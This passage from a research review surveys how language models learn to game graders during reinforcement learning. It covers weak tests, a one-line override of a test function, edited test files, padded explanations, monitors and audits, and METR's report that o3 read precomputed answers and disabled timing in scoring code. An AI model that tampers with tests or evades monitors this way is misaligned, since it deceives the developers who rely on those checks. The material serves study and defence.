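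Neither the 47.57% figure nor the comparison on held-out problems with weak original tests was preregistered. On those problems, the first model scored 1.6 points higher when the extra tests had supplied its reward, but the DeepSeek model scored 1.4 points lower, so this is weak evidence of harm.

### Mistakes that were there from the start

The share of rewarded answers that were accepted errors rose only slightly, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, even though the original tests rewarded wrong code throughout.

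In an exploratory part of the study, Zhang then looked at 11 cases in which the same wrong output kept earning a reward, and sampled answers to those problems from the untrained models. In nine cases, the output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted answers as among the trained models'. Zhang concludes that the weak tests were selecting mistakes the models already made, and that training had not taught them to exploit the tests.

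GRPO helps to explain why the errors didn't spread. If a group contains a correct answer and a wrong answer that passes the tests, both get the same reward and the same advantage, so training doesn't favor either one. Wrong code gets all of the positive advantage only when every passing answer in the group is wrong, which happened in 11.9% of groups with at least one passing answer. The policy also didn't settle on repeating one wrong program. On the problem with the largest persistent error, all 55 truly wrong answers were different programs.

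In a preregistered follow-up, Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps and again found no growth. The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek, because the Llama runs had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise.

Although each of the five main runs lasted 400 steps, the policy saw each of the 250 problems only about three times, so it had little chance to learn a mistake that is rewarded on only one problem. This estimate comes from the number of accepted errors. If those 2,821 errors were 8.82% of all answers, the five runs produced about 32,000 answers, or 16 per step. With eight answers per problem, that is two problems per step.

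### Replacing the test function

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied a loophole that works on every problem. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 992 medium and hard exercises from the programming site LeetCode. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the answer. If the answer defines its own function with that name, Python uses the new definition in place of the real one. The policy can therefore pass by adding a single line:

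`def run_tests(): pass`

Code that compiles earns 0.5 points, and passing the tests earns another 3. The researchers also run the real tests separately as a held-out scorer, and the result doesn't affect the reward. An answer counts as a hack if it passes its own version of the tests but fails the real ones.

In the first version of this experiment, from 2025, the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers, or about one attempt every four steps at 256 answers per step. Yet hacking took over within about 80 to 100 steps in every run without countermeasures.

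The trained policy hacked on 79% of evaluation problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem but still replaced the test function. The researchers gave the function other names in the evaluation, so the policy hadn't merely memorized `run_tests`. Some of its replacement functions did nothing, some printed results without checking them, and some contained tests that fitted its own wrong answer.

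Wong and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with ten seeds, and the model again turned to hacking in every run without countermeasures. They then switched to easier problems, which raised the untrained model's success rate from 20% to 49%. With these problems, the model turned to hacking in only 60% of runs, and did so about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so easier problems seem to prevent some hacking as well as delay it.

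The GRPO formula suggests why training may reinforce hacks more strongly on very hard problems. Suppose one of 16 answers to such a problem is a hack that passes the tests and the rest fail. The hack gets an advantage of +3.87. If one of 16 answers to an easier problem is a hack and eight honest answers also pass, the hack and each of those honest answers get only +0.88.

### What the countermeasures cost

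In the 2025 version, the researchers compared several ways to stop the hacking, with three runs of each. Most relied on a *monitor* that flags suspected hacks. A flagged answer either lost 3 points or dropped out of the training update, which the researchers call screening. The monitors were:

- an exact check based on the real tests
- the same check with errors added at random, leaving it 90% or 70% accurate
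- an LLM judge
- a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations

With the exact check, hacking stayed below 1% and the policies ended up better at coding than one trained without the loophole. Policies trained with less accurate monitors were generally worse at coding. At the same monitor accuracy, screening lowered performance by 2.3 points less than penalties did, but hacking emerged in more runs. With the LLM judge, hacking emerged in two of the three screened runs, and policies learned much less under either method.

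The researchers also tried *inoculation prompting*. They told the policy during training that hacking was acceptable and removed that instruction afterwards, hoping the policy would stop hacking. Results varied widely between runs, and the prompt that protected best against hacking also reduced performance the most.

A short calculation shows how an accurate monitor can still leave hacking worthwhile. With a 90% accurate monitor and a penalty of 3, a hack earns 0.5 when the monitor catches it and 3.5 when it doesn't:

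0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more if it is correct, but the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, which lowers the average reward by 0.3. If *p* is the chance of solving the problem, the average is 0.2 + 3*p*. This exceeds the average reward for hacking only when *p* is above 20%. By the time hacking breaks out, the policy solves about 35% of problems, so honest attempts average 1.25, but hacking still earns more on the hardest problems.

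In the ten-seed experiments, most runs still turned to hacking despite a penalty from a realistic monitor, either an LLM judge or a probe trained on other kinds of data. After training with Qwen3 235B as the judge, the policy solved 12.7% of the test problems, hardly more than the untrained model's roughly 12%. With GLM 5.1, a more capable judge, it solved 19.4%. Monitors with random errors worked better than real ones of similar accuracy, which matches the earlier results for verifiers.

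### Cheating seeded by a teacher's examples

A policy can also learn to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an arithmetic game in which the policy must combine numbers to reach a target. The policy can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test that checks it. The reward comes from that test, including any edits the policy makes, while a separate program checks the answer against the original problem.

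When the researchers trained eight models with GRPO, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. In one puzzle, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It couldn't find a solution, so it changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

Next, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. They kept every solution that passed the test, a common way to filter such data. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, passed by cheating.

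Those examples were enough to change what several models learned afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not cheat when trained with GRPO alone. After fine-tuning on the examples it still hardly cheated, but reinforcement learning then raised its cheating rate to 96%. It also used a trick from the teacher's examples, rewriting the test so that it always passed. Llama-3.1-8B went through the same training but never learned to cheat.

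Two further experiments show that the cheating examples caused the change. When the researchers removed those examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the policy eventually solved about 78% of the puzzles. They also trained three smaller models on datasets of 2,000 solutions each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Cheating appeared earlier when the dataset contained more cheats, and in two of the models the final rate of cheating was also higher.

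Removing the bad examples worked better than trying to suppress the cheating later. A strict instruction not to touch the test stopped the cheating, but the share of puzzles solved correctly fell to zero. With a milder instruction, that share settled near 40%. A penalty for cheating let the policy keep improving, and in this game a developer could apply the penalty by checking whether the policy had changed anything it shouldn't have.

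### Twenty-six loopholes and a slow learner

The research group EleutherAI had more trouble getting models to cheat. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has a flawed verifier that accepts it, and a secure verifier checks the same answers. A model could work out the flaw from hints in the problem descriptions.

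The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many versions of reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and many of the answers in that gap were genuine attempts with bugs that the incomplete tests missed.

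EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time, but without being asked, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

In later work with GPT-OSS 20B, EleutherAI studied how exploits first appear during fine-tuning. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of the 56 successful exploits had reasoning without words such as "cheat" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint, 16.7% of 192 did. The first exploits seem to have been mostly accidental, with deliberate ones coming later. However, a keyword search is a rough measure of intent, and exploits might develop differently under reinforcement learning.

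### Hidden tests as a held-out scorer

Developers can check code by keeping some tests hidden and out of the reward. This needs no second model, and it catches both weak tests and tampering, as long as the policy can't reach the hidden tests. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training software agents, describes a simple fix for overwritten tests. The developers isolated the protected test files and restored the originals, so the agent's edits couldn't affect the score.

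Information about hidden tests can also leak. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that one public training environment included the names of hidden tests in its feedback. A name like `test_empty_list` (an invented example) would reveal to the policy which special case to handle.

Hidden tests can't detect that a policy copied a correct solution. In *Maco-RL*, an agent that had to fix a bug in Django, a widely used web framework, found the official fix in the project's version history and applied it. Such a fix should pass any valid test, but rewarding it teaches the agent to look for answers instead of writing them. The developers removed the history from the environment.

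A gap between visible and hidden test results also doesn't show what caused it. Khalifa and colleagues compare two programs that passed the visible tests but didn't work in general. One checked for the two lists used in the tests and returned the expected answers, 6 and 14. The other was a real attempt at a solution but mishandled overlapping time intervals, which the visible tests didn't include. They count only the first as reward hacking. They used GPT-5-nano to sort such cases, and its labels had moderate to substantial agreement with human labels.

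In Zhang's results, the weak tests rewarded wrong programs, but a search of those programs found no signs of deliberate hacking.

### Why the two kinds of experiment disagree

The most obvious difference is how widely a trick works. The same line of code defeats the tests on all 992 LeetCode problems, so every success makes the trick more likely on every other problem. A program that passes three weak tests by accident earns a reward on one problem but doesn't help on the next. The djinn results fit this explanation, because each exploit works only against its own verifier. But none of these studies compares a universal loophole with scattered ones while keeping the model, problems and training the same.

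*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) comes closest to combining the two weaknesses. Its tests were incomplete and open to three kinds of tampering. In one, the policy returns an object that Python treats as equal to anything, so any comparison with the right answer succeeds.

During training, a 14-billion-parameter coding model's score on the flawed tests rose to 0.86, while its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Before tampering became dominant, the model wrote more programs that passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete ones. This differs from the flat error rate in Zhang's runs, but the cause is unclear because this experiment also used harder problems, a larger model and a reward that gave partial credit.

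Zhang's 800-step runs only partly test the effect of run length. They showed no growth in accepted errors, but at 16 answers per step, each run produced only about 12,800 answers. In the LeetCode experiment, the policy had written between 20,000 and 26,000 answers by the time hacking took over. A run with more answers per step might give a different result.

Model size alone can't explain which models learn to hack. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, used runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict when a 4-billion-parameter one would start hacking, which would be unlikely to work if the smaller model never hacked. In *Countdown-Code*, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, while some larger ones didn't.

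It is still unclear how model size changes the effect of weak tests, since Zhang's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that better training tests raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, by about 1.5%. That is more than the 0.20 points in Zhang's study, but the two studies also used different benchmarks and training methods.

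The strongest evidence concerns what the policy already does before reinforcement learning, which Countdown-Code tested directly by adding and removing cheating examples. But how often a behavior occurs at the start is a poor predictor of whether it will spread. Wrong answers made up about 15% of the answers that Zhang's weak tests rewarded from the beginning, and that share stayed flat. Attempts to replace the test function began at 0.09% and became dominant.

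Deng and colleagues found something similar within a single setting. In 325 runs on LeetCode problems, a policy that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its answers were hacks. Sampling more answers per problem made policies reach that point sooner, as did ordering the problems from easy to hard. The effect of ordering complicates the advice to use easier problems. However, Wong and colleagues replaced hard problems with easier ones, while an easy-to-hard order still ends with hard problems, on which honest attempts usually fail.

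A variation on Zhang's design could separate these explanations. Two groups of runs would use weak tests that accept equally many wrong answers at the start. In the first group, the tests would miss a different bug on each problem. In the second, they would miss the same bug on every problem, such as a failure on negative numbers. If the number of wrong answers the tests accept grew only in the second group, the likely cause would be that the same loophole works on every problem.

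## What an exact score shows and the training record cannot

A developer without hidden tests or a panel of judges still has the training record, which contains every prompt, answer, reward and update. Moya and colleagues prove that this record alone can't show whether a run contains accepted errors. A later experiment instead uses a task in which a program can compute the true reward of every answer.

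### When reward rises and correctness falls

In the made-up run described earlier, correctness fell because the worsening mix of accepted answers cost more than rising acceptance added. Let *p* be the share of answers accepted and *q* the share of those that are wrong. Still assuming that the verifier accepts every correct answer, Moya and colleagues write the condition for such a fall as

*p* × (growth rate of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (growth rate of *p*)

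Two effects can make *q* grow. *Hack bias* reinforces accepted errors in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. *Correctness-to-hack leakage* occurs when the feature that separates correct answers from rejected ones is even stronger in accepted errors. Suppose rejected answers sound hesitant, correct ones fairly confident and accepted errors very confident. Training that makes the policy sound more confident then favors the errors. Leakage can also work against the errors.

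The simplest case in the paper has one prompt with three possible answers (a correct one, an accepted error and a rejected one) and a separate parameter for each. In this case, the accepted error gains on the correct answer whenever it is already more common. The table applies the paper's formulas to two invented starting points, with rates of change in arbitrary units.

| | Many rejected answers | Few rejected answers |
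|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 20% |
| Accepted error | 30% | 70% |
| Rejected | 50% | 10% |
| Rate of change of the reward | +0.095 | +0.013 |
| Rate of change of correctness | +0.032 | −0.005 |

In the first column, the correct answer and the accepted error both gain probability as the rejected answer loses it. In the second, the rejected answer has little probability left to lose, so some of the accepted error's gain comes from the correct answer. A run can therefore improve at first and get worse later with the same verifier.

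Moya and colleagues saw this in small simulated problems in which the verifier accepted two-thirds of answers at the start. The reward rose whether 10%, 30% or 50% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. Correctness rose throughout in the 10% case, rose and then fell in the 30% case, and fell from the beginning in the 50% case.

### Two runs with the same record

Suppose a policy has to write a function that averages a list of numbers, and the tests never include an empty list. Some of the accepted programs crash when given one. Those programs are accepted errors if the developer needs the function to handle empty lists, but they are correct if the function will never receive one.

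The proof compares two training runs, one for each possibility, that use the same random choices:

1. Both runs start from the same policy.
2. They draw the same prompt, and the policy writes the same answer.
3. The verifier is the same in both runs, so it gives the same reward.
4. The training algorithm uses only the record, so it makes the same update.

The policies and records still match after the update, and the same argument applies to every later step, so the two records stay identical however long training lasts. A monitor that uses only the record must therefore raise an alarm in both runs or in neither. If the monitor makes random choices, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. For example, if it raises an alarm in 90% of runs with accepted errors, it also does so in 90% of runs without them. More detailed logs wouldn't help, because the record in the proof can already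 include the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

Knowing that a run contains errors doesn't show which answers are wrong. For any labeling of the accepted answers as right or wrong, the opposite labeling fits the same record, so a monitor that judges an answer correctly under one labeling misjudges it under the other. Nor can any correction based only on the record guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. An update that achieves this under one labeling loses correct answers without reducing errors under the other.

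This limit applies to KL penalties too. If the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is *K*, the share of its answers that are accepted errors can't have changed by more than √(*K*/2). When *K* is 0.02, that is at most 10 percentage points. When *K* is 2, the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing. Even a small *K* limits only the size of the change, not its direction, so the share of errors may still have gone up.

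The proof rules out a monitor that is guaranteed to work whatever the correct answers are, but a particular monitor may still work well on a particular task. The proof assumes a fixed verifier and no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. It holds even if the verifier rejects some correct answers, because allowing for such rejections only adds more possibilities that fit the record.

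### What audited answers add

In an *audit*, someone checks an accepted answer and records whether it is really correct. Each audit rules out every labeling inconsistent with its result. In the averaging example, one audit of a program that crashes on an empty list would distinguish the two runs.

Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct training. At each step, they estimate which change to the policy would make accepted errors more common, remove the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, and then move the policy in the opposite direction. If acceptance grows as before while accepted errors become rarer, correct answers must become more common.

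They tested this on the digit task from the start of this reference, where the verifier checks only the last two of twelve digits. Each run sampled 320 answers, and the results are averages over five runs.

| | Audits per run | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO, every accepted answer audited | 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
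| GRPO, a quarter of accepted answers audited | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% |

A simpler correction, which left acceptance unprotected, ended slightly higher, at 98.4% correct with full auditing. Protecting acceptance mainly sped up learning. After five of the twenty rounds, correctness was 85.0% with protection and 65.6% without it.

The model had already practiced on correct solutions, and the audits contained no mistakes. A developer whose run produces millions of answers couldn't audit a quarter of them, and the experiment doesn't show how small a fraction would be enough.

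Checking for accepted errors takes less work than correcting them. Suppose a developer audits 300 randomly chosen accepted answers from one checkpoint and finds no errors. If a share *e* of all accepted answers were wrong, the probability of this result would be

(1 − *e*)^300

If 1% of accepted answers were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have a 4.9% chance of containing no errors. A developer who audits 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 1% of accepted answers are wrong. If one of the 300 is wrong, that limit rises to about 1.6%. The limit after *n* audits without an error is about 3/*n*, so 60 audits give a limit of 5% and 3,000 give 0.1%.

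The calculation assumes that the auditor catches every error. An auditor who misses half of them can only conclude that less than about 2% of accepted answers are wrong. The limit also applies only to the checkpoint that produced the answers. It is an average over prompts, so errors could still be common on one rare type of question.

A large increase in errors is much easier to find. In the made-up run where correctness fell from 45% to 40%, auditing 20 accepted answers would reveal about two errors early in training and ten later.

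### Explaining why a request was blocked

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task that needs no audits because a program can score every answer exactly. The task uses a set of rules for whether an AI agent may take an action such as sending an email. The rules depend on ten features of a request, including the tool, the destination, the user's role and any earlier violations. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can work out the decision for all of them. The policy is given a request, the rules and the decision, and writes a few sentences explaining why the rules led to that decision.

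The program then checks the features that the explanation cites. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever values the other features have. It is *minimal* if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. For example, if the only rule that applies blocks requests that send passwords to a public website, the minimal sufficient reason for the block consists of two features, the passwords and the public destination.

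Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. The true reward combines them:

true reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program subtracts a penalty if the explanation is too long or states the wrong decision. In the password example, an explanation that cites just the two relevant features scores 1. One that cites all ten has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.33.

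Arunkumar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on example explanations, then trained it for 150 steps with an algorithm similar to GRPO. The exact program supplied the reward in two control runs. In the other runs, a faulty verifier supplied it, and the exact program served as a held-out scorer. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's true reward averaged 0.731 on 96 requests under rules it hadn't trained on. The control runs raised this to 0.838 and 0.905.

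### Four outcomes from faulty verifiers

A verifier that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient led the policy to pad its explanations. Citing all ten features is always sufficient, so the policy can get the maximum score without identifying which ones matter. In one run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in a second one. In the control runs, it fell below four. Word counts did not reveal the padding, because they fell in both the padded and control runs. One late explanation cited eight features, of which only three mattered. The faulty verifier scored it 1.00, but its true reward was 0.55. A verifier that measured only recall also led to padding, with a final score of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

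Another verifier checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. The prompt already gave the decision, so almost every explanation passed. In 137 of the 150 steps, the rewards did not differ, so the policy did not change. The true reward ended at 0.714, close to where it began. The policy could get a perfect score without exploiting the verifier, but nothing in that score showed that the policy had stopped learning.

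Random errors weakened the reward signal. The researchers took the exact program's list of cited features and randomly changed some from cited to not cited, or the reverse. When each feature had a 5% chance of changing, the true reward still rose to 0.821. With a 15% chance, about 80% of explanations had at least one feature wrong, and the true reward ended at 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs. With a 30% chance, it ended at 0.641. On average, the noisy scores were lower than the policy's true reward.

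Three other faulty verifiers did little or no harm. One was missing a rule, one did not distinguish between related features, and one used an LLM to identify the cited features. The five runs with these verifiers all ended with a true reward between 0.806 and 0.875. By the end, the verifier with the missing rule gave scores more than 0.3 too low, but this hardly mattered because the algorithm only compares answers to the same prompt, so the advantages stay the same if a verifier takes the same amount off every answer.

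### Measuring selection error before training

*Selection error* measures how often a verifier ranks two explanations in the wrong order. For 60 requests, Arunkumar and colleagues generated test explanations, including accurate, incomplete and padded ones. They took pairs with different true rewards and measured how often the verifier ranked the worse explanation higher, counting each tie as half a mistake. A developer can measure selection error without a policy.

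In this invented example, four of the ten features matter.

| Explanation | True reward | Score for sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the four that matter | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Cites two of the four | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| Cites all ten | 0.57 | 1.0 |

The verifier correctly ranks the accurate explanation above the incomplete one. It ties the accurate and padded explanations, which counts as half a mistake, and wrongly ranks the padded one above the incomplete one. The selection error is (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5.

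The next table compares the measured selection errors with the results of training. The third column shows how far above or below the true reward the verifier scored the test explanations, on average. The last column shows how far each run ended below the control runs' average of 0.871.

| Verifier | Selection error | Average score error | Loss of true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.204 and 0.232 |
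| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.179 |
| Right decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.158 |
| 5% noise | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.051 |
| 15% noise | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.193 and 0.223 |
| 30% noise | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.230 |
| Missing rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | −0.003 and 0.031 |
| Related features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.027 and 0.065 |
| LLM identifies the features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.006 |

Verifiers with a selection error below 0.1 did little damage, and those above 0.19 did much more. But the damage wasn't proportional to selection error. The verifier that checked only the decision had by far the largest selection error, yet it did less damage than several others because it caused so few updates.

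Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiply selection error by the share of steps that changed the policy. Relative to that product, verifiers whose scores were too high on average did 2.3 times as much damage as those whose scores were too low. This difference depends on the adjustment, since the sufficiency verifier and the one with 15% noise had similar selection errors and did about the same total damage. The researchers also fitted this relationship after these runs, so it needed testing on new ones.

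### What replicated and what didn't

Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program in different software and trained Qwen3-4B and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, under eight further configurations. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward compared with an exact reward in all ten new comparisons, and in seven the drop was more than twice its standard error. Each time, the policy also cited more features than its control. The verifier with the missing rule and the one that merged related features again did little harm.

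The size of the loss didn't replicate. The sufficiency verifier caused an average loss of 0.218 in the original runs but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision, but none accounted for the difference. Noise at 15% also caused much smaller losses, 0.018 and 0.012 in the new runs compared with about 0.2 in the original ones.

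The loss depended on the starting policy. Phi-3.5-mini showed almost no loss at first, but after more fine-tuning on example explanations, it lost 0.087 with the same verifier. A policy may need a certain level of skill before it can exploit a verifier. The researchers couldn't test models above 4 billion parameters because an 8-billion-parameter model didn't fit on their hardware.

Unstable training can also look like reward hacking. An earlier training setup used larger learning steps and had no cap on update size. In that setup, 15% noise drove the true reward down to 0.083, and one run collapsed to 0.401 even though the reward was exact.

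The researchers also converted 14 public access policies into the same format. The selection errors were similar, but the untrained model already explained these decisions well, and training changed too little for the researchers to measure any damage. On five of these policies, the padding model from the main experiment cited nearly every relevant feature and had the highest average score of six models, although the differences were within the margin of error. The program computes its formula exactly, but someone must still choose how heavily the formula penalizes irrelevant reasons.

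### Which verifier errors matter

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training can tolerate a lot of random error in the test results. They trained Qwen3 8B on the MBPP programming problems and sometimes reversed the results for all the answers to a prompt at once. When they did this up to 20% of the time, the average score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% reached with correct results. At 30%, it was about 2 points below that baseline. These estimates are rough because there were only 90 validation problems. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

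The GRPO formula helps to explain this. Reversing every result in a group turns each advantage *A* into −*A*. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × (−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*) × *A*

At a 20% error rate, the average update keeps 60% of its strength and points in the right direction. Errors that affected individual answers did more harm than errors that affected whole groups, probably because they changed which answers in a group looked best. At a 10% error rate, the best scores were about 86%, compared with 90% for training with correct results.

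Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a judge that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the training reward kept rising while the score on real tests peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the real-test score peaked at 87.1%. They did only one training run with each judge and don't identify what the policy exploited. They caution that their results don't show that training can withstand persistent biases.

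Egashira and colleagues studied such biases in the arithmetic experiments described earlier. A verifier that accepted any answer containing "python" destroyed the policy's accuracy, but one that accepted any answer containing "Certainly" did not. The researchers explain the difference with a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a correct verifier. Suppose a group has two correct and two wrong answers, so their true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only the wrong answers contain the trigger, its conditional advantage is −1.

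In tests of many short phrases as triggers, accuracy collapsed when the phrase was common at the start of training and had a negative conditional advantage. If a common phrase had a positive conditional advantage, accuracy usually leveled off early. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage could also spread, while rare phrases with a negative one became rarer and did no harm. A developer can estimate a phrase's frequency and conditional advantage before training, but only with correct labels and some idea of what the trigger might be.

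A verifier that makes fewer errors can train a less accurate policy. In one experiment, a verifier accepted sums within a certain distance above or below the correct answer, and the policy's accuracy leveled off. A second version accepted wrong sums on only one side of the correct answer, so it accepted strictly fewer of them. Accuracy ended up lower, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

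In contrast, a verifier that rejected every answer in English at first rejected almost all correct answers, but this only delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. After that, both could earn rewards, but only for correct sums.

Gupta and Joshi use this distinction to reconcile studies that seem to disagree about noise. They also describe an intermediate case, in which the reference answers are wrong in the same way every time because they come from the model's own mistakes. This lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points across five mathematics benchmarks when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The policy can't learn a general trick from such errors, but they don't average out either. They affect particular problems, like the weak tests in Zhang's test-suite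 audit.

The most dangerous errors therefore rank a bad answer above a better one to the same prompt because of a feature the policy can produce on many prompts. Random errors are usually less harmful, but Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which they lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study's training settings may explain part of this.

Evidence that training tolerates a noisy verifier also comes mostly from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about the reason, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. Good results with a noisy verifier may therefore partly reflect what the model learned before this training.

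Using a correct verifier on some training steps can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues found that using one every ten steps mostly repaired the runs that had leveled off, but the collapsing run needed one every second step. Even then, the trigger usually remained common, but the policy learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Why strange answers can still reveal hacking

Reading the answers can still show that some are wrong, even though they are part of the training record that the proof covers. A person who sees "Thought Process:" as the complete answer to a math problem can tell that it is wrong because they know, from outside the record, that a math answer must contain a result. That knowledge rules out every labeling in which the answer is correct, just as an audit would. Moya and colleagues explicitly allow for this, and their proof does not apply when a monitor can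 use knowledge that connects an answer's content with its correctness.

Automatic checks rely on outside knowledge too. A program can count repeated phrases from the training record alone, but someone has to decide that a good answer wouldn't repeat itself so much. The self-internalization gap needs no judge, but it depends on evidence that answers written with the rubric in view are good.

Another check is to reword a model's solutions and score them again, since rewording a sound solution doesn't make it unsound. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a process reward model. When researchers rephrased the policy's answers, it lost 43% of its gain in reward. At least that much of the gain must have depended on the wording.

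Some hacked answers look normal to anyone who doesn't know the task well. In the digit task, a copied hint is a row of twelve digits, like a correct answer. The padded explanations were fluent and of ordinary length. A developer could have noticed that the policy was citing more features, but without knowing which ones affected the decision, they couldn't have told whether the explanations were becoming more thorough or just longer lists.

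## How often models game their graders

In the training experiments described so far, the share of answers that hacked the grader ranged from almost none to nearly all, depending on the loophole. Commercial models are harder to study because outsiders can't see their training rewards, so researchers give the finished model a set of tasks and count how often it cheats. As with the train puzzles, the model earns no reward for its answers in these tests.

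### Two rates for o3

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, studied an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Its report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the scoring software for the correct answer, which the software had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled a step the software needed to time the calculation, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly.

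METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function there. That made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

Part of the difference may come from how METR searched. On HCAST, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the transcripts and people reviewed the runs it flagged. On RE-Bench, people looked at runs with unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found hacks. Reading every run turned up many attempted hacks that hadn't produced a high score.

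METR also tried both methods on the same RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The check for high scores found three hacks and the language model found four, with two in common, so there were at least five. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals they have missed. If the two methods miss hacks independently, the estimated total is:

3 × 4 / 2 = 6

The numbers are tiny, but the true total could be higher because both methods would probably miss a subtle hack. METR warns that its counts may be significant underestimates.

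METR also had to decide what to count as reward hacking. In one task, o3 often tried to read an answer file, and METR counted these attempts even though the file didn't exist.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

By June 2026, cheating could change METR's best-known measurement, a model's *time horizon*, by a factor of more than 20. The time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model attempts each task six times. METR looks for hacks using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious runs.

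For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours)
- 71 hours without the runs that involved cheating (95% interval: 13 to 11,400 hours)
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

A made-up example shows how the estimate can move so far. Suppose a model passes 90% of one-hour tasks and 75% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 9 to 1 on the short tasks and 3 to 1 on the long ones, so they fall by a factor of 3 when tasks become 16 times as long. If that pattern continues, the odds reach 1 to 1 at 16 × 16 = 256 hours, which is the model's time horizon. Now suppose that 33 of the 75 percentage points on the long tasks came from cheating. Counting those runs as failures lowers the long-task pass rate to 42% and the time horizon to about 11 hours.

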